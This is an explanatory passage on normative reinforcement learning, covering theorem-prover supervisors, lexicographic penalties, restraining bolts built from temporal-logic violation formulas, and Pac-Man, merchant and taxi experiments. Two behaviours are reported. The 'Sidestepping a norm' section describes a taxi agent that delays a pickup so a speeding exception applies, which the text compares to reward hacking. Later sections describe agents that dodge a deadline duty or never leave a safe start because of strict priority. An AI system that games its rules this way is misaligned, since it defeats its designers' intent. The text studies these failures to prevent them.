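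The agent then has to weigh the two values against each other, which is a multi-objective RL problem. The 2022 paper compares two methods. In linear scalarisation, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + w × Q_N(s, a), where w is a positive weight. In thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, it keeps only the actions with the highest Q_N and picks the one with the highest Q among them. The general method also caps Q_N at a threshold, but Neufeld sets the threshold to 0, which Q_N never exceeds, so the cap has no effect.

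For example, let Q be 310 for going north and 140 for going east, and let Q_N be −1 for north and 0 for east. The lexicographic agent goes east, but the scalarised agent does so only if w is greater than 170.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies violate the norms least. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies every policy's expected total penalty by ten, so the ranking stays the same. A lexicographic agent therefore does not need its penalty tuned. A scalarised agent still does, because it adds penalties to points. In the example, with w = 100, a penalty of 1 sends Pac-Man north, which scores 210 against 140 for east. A penalty of 2 lowers north's score to 110 and sends him east. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight exists whenever full compliance is possible, but someone still has to compute it.

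### What the agent learned

The main test used the small maze with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 test games under a norm base that amounts to the vegan one.

| Training | Supervisor during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Task only | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
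| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

Both ways of combining the objectives led to the same policy, so the norm-guided rows in the table cover both. The supervisor alone stopped the violations but made the agent play much worse. Norm-guided training prevented five out of six violations and left the score almost unchanged. Using the supervisor with norm-guided training gave the best result, and the one ghost still eaten was due to the power-pellet accident described earlier.

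The standard maze has too many states for a table of Q-values, so the agent estimated them from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. After 300 training games, the scalarised agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games without supervision, while an agent trained only on the task ate 43 under supervision. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* attributes the improvement to the agent avoiding some traps between two ghosts, but a difference of nine ghosts could be due to chance. With both norm-guided training and supervision, the number of ghosts eaten fell to 21. All these agents won 90 to 92 per cent of their games.

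The lexicographic agent failed in this maze because it stayed in its starting position, where it could not break a norm. When norms have strict priority, even a tiny estimated risk of breaking one outweighs any number of points, and rough estimates are likely to show some risk almost everywhere.

Features also limit which norms an agent can learn. When Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost in the standard maze, Pac-Man kept avoiding both ghosts because the feature that counted nearby ghosts did not distinguish their colours. After Neufeld split it into one feature per colour, Pac-Man ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. Under the run-time supervisor, with the same permission and the old features, Pac-Man ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. So a new norm may require changes to a trained agent's features, and a programmer has to notice when it does.

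### Counting violations

An agent cannot learn contrary-to-duty obligations from a yes-or-no verdict. The merchant from the earlier experiments must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, must negotiate by handing over the goods. In a dangerous area, every action breaks the first norm and so receives the same penalty. When Neufeld trained the merchant this way in 2024, it took the right route but fought the bandits, because fighting let it keep its goods.

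Larger penalties for worse violations might help, but then someone would have to choose their sizes, which the method was supposed to avoid. Neufeld instead adds a count V(s, a) of the obligations that hold in state s and remain unfulfilled if the agent takes action a. The agent chooses in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the highest Q_N.
2. Among these, keep the actions with the lowest V.
3. Among these, take the action with the highest Q.

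Fighting involves two violations, being in the dangerous area and failing to negotiate, while handing over the goods involves only the first. When the program counts violations, the merchant hands over the goods. Counting adds almost no computation, because the program gets both the penalty and the count from a single run of the prover.

Q_N comes first so that the agent considers long-run violations before immediate ones. In another test, the merchant could avoid the second dangerous area, but would then have to cross two more. It chose to enter the second area and handed over its goods there, accepting one violation to prevent two. An agent that minimised V first would have taken the detour and broken the norm more often.

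The count only breaks ties. Q_N depends on how many steps contain a violation, so a step that breaks five norms is penalized the same as a step that breaks one. The agent would therefore choose to break five norms at once over breaking one norm on each of two occasions. Discounting also gives distant violations less weight. With γ = 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now.

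Another gap is that the agent has no incentive to avoid causing conflicts between norms. In the example of the driver who speeds to hospital with a dying child, the duty to hurry defeats the speed limit, so the prover reports no violation and the agent loses no points. This is reasonable if the emergency was nobody's fault, but an agent whose own actions brought about the conflict isn't penalised either.

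### From a table to a neural network

Neural networks can estimate Q-values in worlds too large for a table, without hand-picked features. Neufeld's strict ordering did not work with estimated values, so Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the learning algorithm with Skalse and colleagues' 2022 algorithm. The penalty at each step is the number of violations, so a step that breaks two norms gets twice the penalty of a step that breaks one.

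The new algorithm adds a tolerance, so an action whose Q_N is almost the highest still counts as one of the best. It also changes how the agent updates its Q-values for the task, taking the maximum only over next actions that are among the best for the norms. This addresses the problem that left the supervised Pac-Man waiting beside a power pellet.

Schiehl trained five copies of each agent for 19,000 games in the small maze. The table shows averages over the five copies, with 1,000 test games for each.

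| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games | Time for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, task only | 81.8% | 526 | 586 | 4 minutes |
| Network, task only | 94.5% | 735 | 993 | 40 minutes |
| Table, norms first | 95.5% | 556 | 37 | 16 minutes |
| Network, norms first | 95.0% | 545 | 1 | 8 hours |

The networks trained on the norms ate six ghosts in 5,000 games, and one copy ate all six. The best copy won every test game without a supervisor and averaged 597 points. The maximum without eating the ghost is 599.

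These results also help explain why Neufeld's agent ate 142 ghosts. After 9,000 training games, Schiehl's table-based agent ate 118 ghosts, about as many as Neufeld's. After 19,000 games, the average was 37. Many violations by trained agents may therefore be due to unfinished learning.

Schiehl also built a maze without food, in which Pac-Man stands between two ghosts and can't win. Eating a ghost was forbidden, and eating the blue one was worse than eating the orange one. When the table-based agent could stand still, it did so in every test game and lost without eating a ghost. When it had to move east or west, it always moved towards the orange ghost. It had learned to follow the secondary duty only when it couldn't avoid eating a ghost, rather than to eat orange ghosts for points.

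In the standard maze, however, the network trained on the norms won only 3 per cent of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games. The network trained only on the task won 17 per cent and ate 1,080 ghosts. Even after 54,000 training games, such a network won only 68 per cent, whereas Neufeld's agents with hand-picked features won about 90 per cent after 300. The main difficulty was evidently learning the game, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether lexicographic objectives work in larger worlds. Training and testing the agent with norms took a day, and Schiehl could not try many other network designs or settings.

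### Plans as demonstrations

An agent that already plays well should not have to retrain from scratch when someone adds a norm. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues therefore adapt an existing neural policy by training it further on plans from an ASP planner, which serve as demonstrations. These show the agent better moves, which it would have to find by trial and error if it were only penalized for bad ones.

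Plans were only a stopgap in the work on policy fixes, but here they help produce the new policy. An agent that learns from a planner can also learn the planner's mistakes, as happened on one level of Schmitt's FrozenLake.

### Advisers with different views

The systems described so far train the agent on one agreed norm base. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO system, presented in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), lets several stakeholders argue about when a norm applies. It combines norm-guided RL with two earlier designs for artificial advisers.

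In the main example, the agent drives a taxi, and its advisers represent the taxi company and the police. Each adviser is a set of rules and arguments that someone has written in advance. After every action, the program

1. extracts facts from the new state, such as "the taxi has stopped on the road";
2. collects the arguments that each adviser can build from these facts;
3. works out which norms survive the arguments against them;
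4. gives the agent a penalty of 1 for each surviving norm that it has broken.

Suppose the taxi stops on the road next to a car park. Stopping on the road is forbidden. The company's adviser objects that the vehicle is a taxi, and taxis are normally exempt. The police adviser replies that there is a parking space nearby. This defeats the company's argument, so the prohibition stands and the agent receives a penalty. If two arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which one prevails.

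Like DDL, the reasoning uses rules, exceptions and exceptions to exceptions, but the exceptions come from different parties. The advisers assess only the outcome of an action, so they do not have to estimate its probability in advance. The agent learns these probabilities through its two sets of Q-values and gives the norms priority. After training, the company can keep its internal rules private by removing the advisers from the taxi. An investigator can reconnect them after an accident to see which norms were in force.

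Alcaraz tested the system on a 10-by-10 grid with three norms: keep off the pavement, do not speed, and do not stop on the road. After two million training steps, which took about ten minutes, the agent reached 77 points without breaking a norm, out of a maximum of 79 for a compliant agent.

Alcaraz also tried a tolerance like Schiehl's, so that the agent would not give up a large reward to avoid a small risk. When the tolerance was as large as one violation, the agent took a shortcut across the pavement and earned more points. A tolerance of this size permits one deliberate violation as well as absorbing errors in the estimates.

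### Sidestepping a norm

In one version of the game, the taxi loses no points for time until it picks up its passenger. The norms exempt it from the speed limit if it is evening and it has a passenger, because it then counts as late. The agent learned to wait until evening to pick up the passenger and then drive fast to the destination. The taxi loses half a point for each fast step and a whole point for each slow one, so the agent earned the maximum score of 140.5 without breaking any norm.

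Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns rewards in a way its designers did not intend. The exception was meant for passengers who are running late, but the agent caused the delay itself. Similarly, a delivery robot that is permitted to enter the cycle lane when the road is blocked could learn to wait for a lorry to park, or even to block the road itself. A theory that contains only the present facts would permit entry in either case, because the road is blocked.

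Alcaraz argues that it is unrealistic to rely on careful drafting alone, such as limiting the exception to delays the taxi did not cause, because designers have often overlooked such flaws in computer systems. A remedy must also prevent these tricks without forbidding sensible behaviour. For example, nobody objects when a driver avoids a parking ban by waiting until it ends at six o'clock. Alcaraz therefore tests possible remedies in small decision problems that differ, among other things, in whether the agent or an outside event cancels the norm, and in whether the agent could have reached its goal with full compliance.

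The taxi could learn this trick only because the exception affected its rewards during training. A filter added to a finished policy creates no such incentive, because the agent learned its behavior without the norms.

### Training or correction at run time?

Training lets the agent learn the norm and the task together. A car that discovers a road is private only when a supervisor blocks the way has to turn round, whereas a car trained with the norm would have chosen another route from the start. In the small Pac-Man maze, the supervised agent won 86 per cent of its games with norm-guided training and 47 per cent without it.

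Training makes the norms hard to change. An operator can give the run-time supervisor a new norm base at any moment, but Schiehl points out that a trained agent has to be retrained from scratch. Alcaraz partly solves this by adding a switch for each norm to the agent's state, which a person can set to "on", "off" or "let the advisers decide". During training, the program sometimes forced the speed limit on at random, and the agent learned to obey it even when an exception would have applied. The switches work only for norms that were part of the training. Attackers could also use them to turn norms off, so Alcaraz suggests leaving out the switches for the most sensitive norms.

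Training also gives a weaker guarantee than the supervisor does. The supervisor never lets through an action that its theory forbids if a permitted one is available. The proofs for norm-guided RL apply to an agent that has learned the correct Q-values, and an engineer can't easily tell whether a particular agent has. After 9,000 games, Neufeld's agent still ate a ghost in about one game in seven.

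Q_N also makes the agent's choices harder to explain, because it reduces the whole norm base to one number per action. Neufeld proposes running the prover after training, but only when the agent chooses an action that involves a violation, and saving a report. The report can show which norm the agent broke, but not why it learned to break it.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* recommends using both methods, so that the agent avoids most traps by itself and the supervisor blocks the avoidable violations that remain. The drawback is that a theorem prover has to run during training and again in use. Neufeld's "normative filter" avoids much of this computation. Before training, a program runs the prover on every action paired with every combination of the facts that the norms mention, and stores the number of violations in a table. The agent can then use the table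 for penalties during training and for blocking actions afterwards.

For the merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds. It cut the time for 500 training games from 733 milliseconds to 3, and the time for 3,000 games from 4.5 seconds to 0.02. But each additional fact doubles the table's size. Ten facts have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion, so a table for a large traffic code would need to leave out the combinations that never occur.

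## When do automata and penalties do better than a reasoner?

A program can replace the theorem prover with a small automaton for each norm. Each automaton detects violations and subtracts points from the agent's reward. It also records what has happened so far, so it can handle deadlines, unlike the defeasible theories in the earlier experiments.

### Linear temporal logic

The automata come from formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A formula is true or false of a trace, the sequence of states the agent passes through.

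| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ○p | p is true in the next state |
| ◇p | p is true now or at some later point |
| □p | p is true now and at every later point |
| p U q | q is true at some point, and p is true until then |

For example, □(lane → slow) is true if the delivery robot goes slowly whenever it is in the cycle lane. Standard LTL is defined over infinite traces, but a training game ends, so the work on penalties uses LTLf, the version for finite traces.

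A program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one to another according to the facts at each step. If it is in a "final" state, the trace so far satisfies the formula. Consider a formula for an overdue library book:

◇(borrow ∧ (¬return U friday))

The automaton starts in the state "no loan" and moves to "on loan" when the agent borrows a book. If the agent returns the book, the automaton goes back to "no loan". If Friday comes first, it moves to "overdue", its final state. In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but most norms need only a few states.

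### Why "always" does not mean "ought"

It is tempting to translate "p is obligatory" as □p and "p is permitted" as ◇p. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tests this translation on a fictional privacy act with three sections:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it makes up for the illegal collection.
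- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This makes up for the offence of collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so it also had no right to collect medical information. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

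Under the formulas, the company counts as compliant, which is the opposite verdict. In the temporal version, the third section includes the formula "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information". The company did collect personal information, so the condition is false and the formula is true. The trace satisfies the other formulas too.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault, since "this will happen" does not mean "this is allowed". They describe the illegal traces directly. Let C stand for a court order, A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it and D for collecting medical information. A trace violates the act if

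◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B))).

This formula classifies the company correctly. Governatori had already conceded that someone could describe the compliant traces in LTL, but considered this useless because a person must first work out which norms hold and when. Working that out takes a few minutes for three sections, but for a traffic code it is most of the work a reasoner is supposed to do.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no LTL operator can represent obligation itself. Suppose an operator were true of exactly the traces that comply with an obligation. A trace that complies with the obligation also complies with the obligation's negation, because that negation is a permission and nobody can violate a permission. The operator and its negation would therefore both be true of the trace, which is a contradiction.

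LTL can express a compliance specification, such as □(q → p) for "p is obligatory when q". Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm that produces such specifications from a DDL norm base. It runs the theorem prover on every possible combination of facts, records the combinations that involve a violation, and writes a formula that rules them out. The prover handles exceptions, rankings and constitutive norms before training starts.

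The method has trouble with actions, because its formulas refer only to states. In one test, a merchant who already carries wood must not cut down another tree. The algorithm expresses cutting as a move from a state with a tree to a state with wood. If the next cell already contained wood, the formula would also forbid the merchant to walk there from the tree.

Secondary duties are a more basic problem. Forrester's norms, "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently", are an example. Only traces without any killing comply with both, so the second norm adds nothing to the specification. Leaving out the first norm would make gentle killing fully acceptable. In the earlier merchant experiment, keeping both norms produced an agent that could not leave home, and leaving out the first produced one that walked through every dangerous area. Conflicting norms cause similar trouble, because no trace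 complies with both. A single formula divides traces into good and bad but does not rank the bad ones, and an agent that cannot avoid a violation needs that ranking.

### From rewards to penalties

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) offers a way to make finer distinctions. A restraining bolt is a set of LTLf formulas, each with its own reward, which the agent receives when its trace satisfies the formula. A primary duty and a secondary one can therefore have separate rewards.

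These rewards depend on the past, which an ordinary Markov decision process does not allow. The program solves this by adding the current state of each automaton to the agent's state. The library automaton, for instance, records that a book is on loan. Ordinary Q-learning then works, and the best policy for the enlarged problem is also the best for the original one.

However, rewarding compliance can draw an agent away from its goal. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car complies with this rule whenever there are no pedestrians. If it earns points for complying, it can collect them by staying on an empty road instead of driving to its destination.

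In their 2024 paper on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues show that sometimes no size of reward avoids this. Their merchant earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item delivered to the market. A norm forbids cutting wood, and the merchant earns r points for every step that does not violate it. The discount factor is 0.9. Starting in an area with bandits, the merchant has three main options:

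| Policy | Steps that earn r | Points from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the norm and take only ore | 10 | 50 for extracting, 100 at the market |
| Break the norm and take ore and wood | 9 | 100 for extracting, 200 at the market |
| Stay with the bandits until the game ends | 15 | −50 at the end |

Cutting wood earns 50 points at once and another 100 six steps later. Obeying is better than cutting only if r is greater than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103. But staying with the bandits brings five extra rewards, and obeying is better than staying only if r is less than 60. No value of r meets both conditions.

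A penalty avoids this problem. If the merchant loses points for cutting wood and gains nothing for complying, staying with the bandits earns no points. Any penalty above 103 then makes obeying the best policy. Neufeld and colleagues call a set of violation formulas with penalties a normative restraining bolt. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations in terms of the sanction that follows a violation.

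### Writing down the violation

Each type of obligation has its own violation formula. In the table, β is the condition that triggers the duty, α is what the agent must do or maintain, and δ is the deadline.

| Obligation | Violation formula |
|---|---|
| Simple: do α whenever β holds | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) |
| Maintenance: once β holds, keep α true until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) |
| Achievement: once β holds, bring about α before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) |

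The library formula has the third form. A school-zone speed limit has the second form, where β is entering the zone, α is staying below the limit, and δ is leaving the zone. The robot violates the norm if it exceeds the limit before it leaves.

Once such a formula becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the trace, so the program resets the automaton after each violation. For simple and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its starting state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state just before the violation, so the agent receives another penalty for every step it continues to break the norm. Without resets, a merchant who had entered one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next.

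An exception is a further formula with a reward that cancels the penalty. The delivery robot's three norms could look like this:

| Formula | Points per step |
|---|---|
| ◇lane | −5 |
| ◇(lane ∧ blocked) | +5 |
| ◇(lane ∧ ¬slow) | −2 |

When the road is blocked, the first two entries cancel out. The robot then loses 10 points for the ten steps of the slow trip through the lane, 15 for the fast trip and 28 for the detour, so it drives slowly through the lane. When the road is clear, the penalty of 5 keeps it out of the lane.

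Neufeld and colleagues tested these devices on the merchant. With a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked, the merchant avoided one dangerous area and handed over its goods in the other, which it had to cross. It could not stay at home because the environment forced it to keep moving towards the market. With a penalty of 50 for reaching the market after sunset, it took a shorter and less profitable route. The program needed no theorem prover because it could look up each automaton's next state in a table, but the researchers had to find the penalties by trial and error.

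### Computing the penalties

In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, replaced trial and error with a calculation. "MORL" stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning. The agent has a separate set of Q-values for each norm, and the programmer ranks the norms. Before training, a program computes how large each penalty has to be:

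1. It finds every policy that would be the best one for some choice of penalties. These policies form the convex hull.
2. It selects the policy that best respects the ranking. This policy has the fewest violations of the top norm, then the fewest of the second norm among the policies that tie, and so on. The agent's task comes last.
3. It uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest penalties that make this policy the best.

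Suppose there is one norm and three policies. Policy A earns 40 points without a violation, B earns 60 with one violation, and C earns 100 with two. With a penalty of r per violation, they are worth 40, 60 − r and 100 − 2r. B beats A only if r is below 20 and beats C only if r is above 40, so it is never the best and does not belong to the convex hull. A is the best if r is above 30, so the program picks a penalty just above 30.

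Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy optimal under the computed penalties first minimises the expected number of violations of the top-ranked norm, with later violations counting for less, and then does the same for each lower norm in turn. If the norms never conflict, an optimal policy minimises the violations of all of them at once. The theorem does not apply to an agent that has not finished learning, and it assumes that the formulas and the labelling function are correct.

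In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid danger. With only the second norm, it circled near its home until time ran out. With both, it crossed the dangerous area on its only way out but avoided the next one, even though the route through it had more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger. The more important norm had the smaller penalty. Penalties also depend on what the agent can gain by breaking each norm, so a reader can't infer the ranking from them.

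Separate Q-values make it easier to change the norms. An operator can suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero and restore it later. The program may have to repeat the third step, but not the first, which takes a lot of computation. In one test, a permission to cut wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut down the second, and then obeyed the ban again. The stored Q-values are still based on the agent following its old policy afterwards, so the theorem does not guarantee the best behaviour after a change. A new norm needs its own Q-values before the agent can use it.

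The calculation takes a lot of time and memory because the number of policies in the convex hull can grow exponentially with the number of states. Each automaton also multiplies the number of states, so ten automata with three states each could multiply it by 59,049. For the sunset and danger norms, the calculation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory, although the merchant's world is a small grid.

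A ranking also cannot cover every situation in which breaking a norm would be right. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) adds a version that treats norms as expressions of human values and permits a violation when those values justify it.

### Six norm bases in Pac-Man

Pac-Man has far too many states for this calculation. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, published in July 2026, Neufeld and colleagues therefore searched for good penalties. For each norm base, they trained five agents with each of 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points. They chose the best combination using a score that relaxes strict priority, which the next section explains. Training one agent for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so a search with such agents takes about 2,500 core-hours.

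The agents are neural networks that receive 83 features of the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, along with the state of each automaton. The experiments combine four norms:

- Vegan: do not eat ghosts.
- Permission: you may eat the blue ghost.
- Hungry: eat a ghost before your score reaches 100.
- Penalty: if you eat a ghost, stop for one move.

The first norm together with the permission makes up the vegetarian norm base. "Hungry" is an achievement obligation, and "penalty" is a contrary-to-duty obligation.

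Neufeld and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy itself and limits the size of each change. They trained 20 agents for each combination of norm base and learning algorithm and tested each agent in 10,000 games. In the table, "forbidden ghosts" means all ghosts in the first two rows and wherever the norms are vegan, but only orange ghosts where the norms are vegetarian.

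| Norms | Algorithm | Games with the "hungry" duty violated | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
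| Hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.032 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | DQN | 17% | 0.206 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry and vegetarian | PPO | 5% | 0.400 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | 12% | 0.860 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 3% | 1.099 | 90% | 1,030 |

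With the vegan norms, the agents broke the ban less than once in a hundred games. With the vegetarian norms, the PPO agents ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for the DQN agents, and scored about 250 points less. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that the features made it hard for PPO to distinguish the ghosts. This problem would not show up in a count of violations alone, because an agent that rarely uses a permission violates nothing.

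The hungry and vegan norms conflict because the first requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost early and the second forbids eating any. The hungry norm has priority, so Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost before the deadline. The PPO agents came close to this, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the deadline in 4 per cent of games.

The DQN agents ate a ghost in fewer than one game in ten, missed the deadline in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. In about half of their games, they neither ate a ghost nor violated the hungry norm. Pac-Man's score must have stayed below 100 in those games, so the deadline never arrived. An agent can therefore avoid violating an achievement obligation with this violation formula by never reaching the deadline. The averages don't show whether the DQN agents learned to exploit this or just played badly.

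The comparison between the algorithms is also uneven because the search tuned the penalties for these two norms with PPO. Tuning is probably not the whole explanation, since DQN also did much worse than PPO in preliminary tests with hand-picked penalties. But penalties clearly matter, because a second set for the hungry and vegetarian norms reduced the DQN agents' missed deadlines from 17 to 8 per cent of games and the forbidden ghosts they ate from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. The average score fell by only about 40 points.

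After eating a ghost, the DQN agents always stopped, as the secondary duty required, while the PPO agents failed to stop about three times in 1,000 games.

### Penalties against planners

Neufeld and colleagues compare their agents with the two methods that rely on an ASP planner: policy fixing, which uses it during play, and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which uses it during training. The figures for both methods come from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues.

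| Method | Vegan: forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Average score | Vegetarian: forbidden ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties, PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Penalties, DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 825 | 0.03 | 88% | 1,139 |
| Policy fixing | 0.19 | 88% | 793 | 0.05 | 74% | 900 |

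Under the vegan norms, the agents trained with penalties ate far fewer ghosts than the others and scored slightly more. Under the vegetarian norms, PPO with penalties had slightly fewer violations than OFTEN-DEEPRL but scored 176 points less. DQN with penalties scored 75 points more than OFTEN-DEEPRL but had more violations.

The agents with penalties also trained on more game steps, and the search for penalties required hundreds of further training runs. But each training step takes considerably longer with a planner, so an equal number of steps would not have meant equal computing time. The planners also need a hand-written model of how ghosts move, whereas the penalties require only the violation formulas. The planners handle only maintenance obligations, so they could not be tested on the hungry norm.

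With the normative supervisor, Pac-Man ate about 0.04 ghosts per game under the vegan norms. The maze was larger, which makes ghosts easier to avoid, but the agent had never encountered the norms in training. Penalties therefore suit norms that rarely change, especially those with deadlines, when there is time for a long training run. The supervisor is better for an operator who needs to change the norms right away.

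### What a penalty cannot derive

An automaton detects violations that someone has already described, but it does not work out what the norms imply. The restraining bolts for Pac-Man contain only regulative norms. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a prover can derive the ban on eating ghosts from a duty of benevolence. To use the same duty in a restraining bolt, a person would have to derive the ban by hand and write it as a formula. If something else later came to count as unkind, DDL would need one more rule, whereas with a restraining bolt someone would have to find every affected formula and retrain the agent.

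Permissions can also depend on other permissions, as in Governatori's privacy act. In a similar rule that Neufeld and colleagues use for the merchant, permission to pick up wood implies permission to cut it. If a later norm gives the merchant another reason to pick up wood, the DDL reasoner automatically extends the permission to cutting. A restraining bolt needs another formula with a reward for each new case. Such a reward also cancels only one particular penalty, so it doesn't protect against a ban added later, whereas an explicit permission in DDL can.

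The explanations are also less detailed than a reasoner's. A program can record which violation formula became true and at which step. If a robot entered the cycle lane, this record would show that it received the penalty but not the reward that would have cancelled it. A proof in DDL would also show why the road did not count as blocked.

A programmer could combine the two approaches by using a theorem prover to generate the violation formulas before training. The algorithm that translates DDL into temporal logic already does something similar, but it merges the whole norm base into one specification. To preserve secondary duties, it would have to produce a separate formula for each norm, so that each violation could have its own penalty.

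## What happens when outcomes are uncertain?

The norm "do not collide" doesn't specify how much risk of a collision a driver may take. A defeasible theory or a violation formula can classify an outcome once it has happened, but an agent also has to decide whether to take an action that might lead to a violation.

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. Route A earns 10 points but leads to a collision 2 per cent of the time. Route B earns nothing and never leads to a collision. The choice depends on the method:

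| Method | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planner, as in conformant planning | B | A collision is possible on route A |
| Strict priority for the norm | B | No number of points makes up for any risk |
| Penalty of w points per collision | A if w is below 500, B if it is above | Route A is worth 10 − 0.02w on average |
| Risk limit per trip | A if the limit is at least 2 per cent, otherwise B | Points count only among routes within the limit |

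The penalty method follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. The first will relieve it, another will cure it and another will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell the last two apart. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, the first drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0.

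The doctor should therefore prescribe the one drug that is certainly not the best, because an agent that always picked the action most likely to be the best would risk the patient's life. The severity of a possible violation matters as well as its likelihood.

Strict priority has a more general problem, which Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out for any view on which one consideration always outweighs another. Such a view can treat risk in three ways, and Huemer objects to all of them:

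- It can forbid any risk of a violation. A ban on punishing innocent people would then rule out all criminal punishment, because no court is ever completely certain of guilt.
- It can forbid only certain violations. The ban would then almost never apply. A normative supervisor would behave like this if its norm base counted only a certain collision as a collision.
- It can set a risk limit. Two actions may then each be permissible although doing both is not.

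For example, a 3 per cent limit on the probability of a collision allows the robot to take route A once, at a risk of 2 per cent. But if it takes route A twice, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 per cent. Over fifty trips it is about 64 per cent. Whether the robot may take route A therefore depends on whether the designer applies the limit to a trip, a day or the robot's whole working life.

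A penalty avoids this inconsistency because expected penalties add across trips. Two trips on route A are worth 20 − 0.04w, so they are worthwhile exactly when one trip is. However, the norm then no longer has absolute priority.

### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld and colleagues apply the argument against zero tolerance to a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car could drive its user to the destination or ignore the user and stay in the garage. Driving always carries some risk of a collision. If staying in the garage carries none, a car that gives the norm strict priority will stay there, however small the risk of driving.

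The car would also neglect its less important norms. Even if one of them required it to take an injured person to hospital, it would stay in the garage. Neufeld's lexicographic Pac-Man had a similar problem and never left its starting position.

The argument depends on the garage being perfectly safe. If it isn't, under strict priority the car goes wherever a collision is less likely, even if the difference is one in a billion. The car might drive around all night because an empty road is slightly safer than the garage.

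Neufeld and colleagues therefore give each policy a score that weakens the priority:

score = E[G / G_max] + Σ b^k(i) · E[(m_i − v_i) / m_i], summed over all norms i.

E is the average over many games. G is the reward the agent collects, and G_max is the highest possible reward. For norm i, v_i is the number of violations in a game and m_i is the highest possible number. The rank k(i) is higher for more important norms, and two norms may share a rank. If the base b is large enough, the highest-scoring policy is the one strict priority would choose. As b approaches 1, the norms and the reward count about equally.

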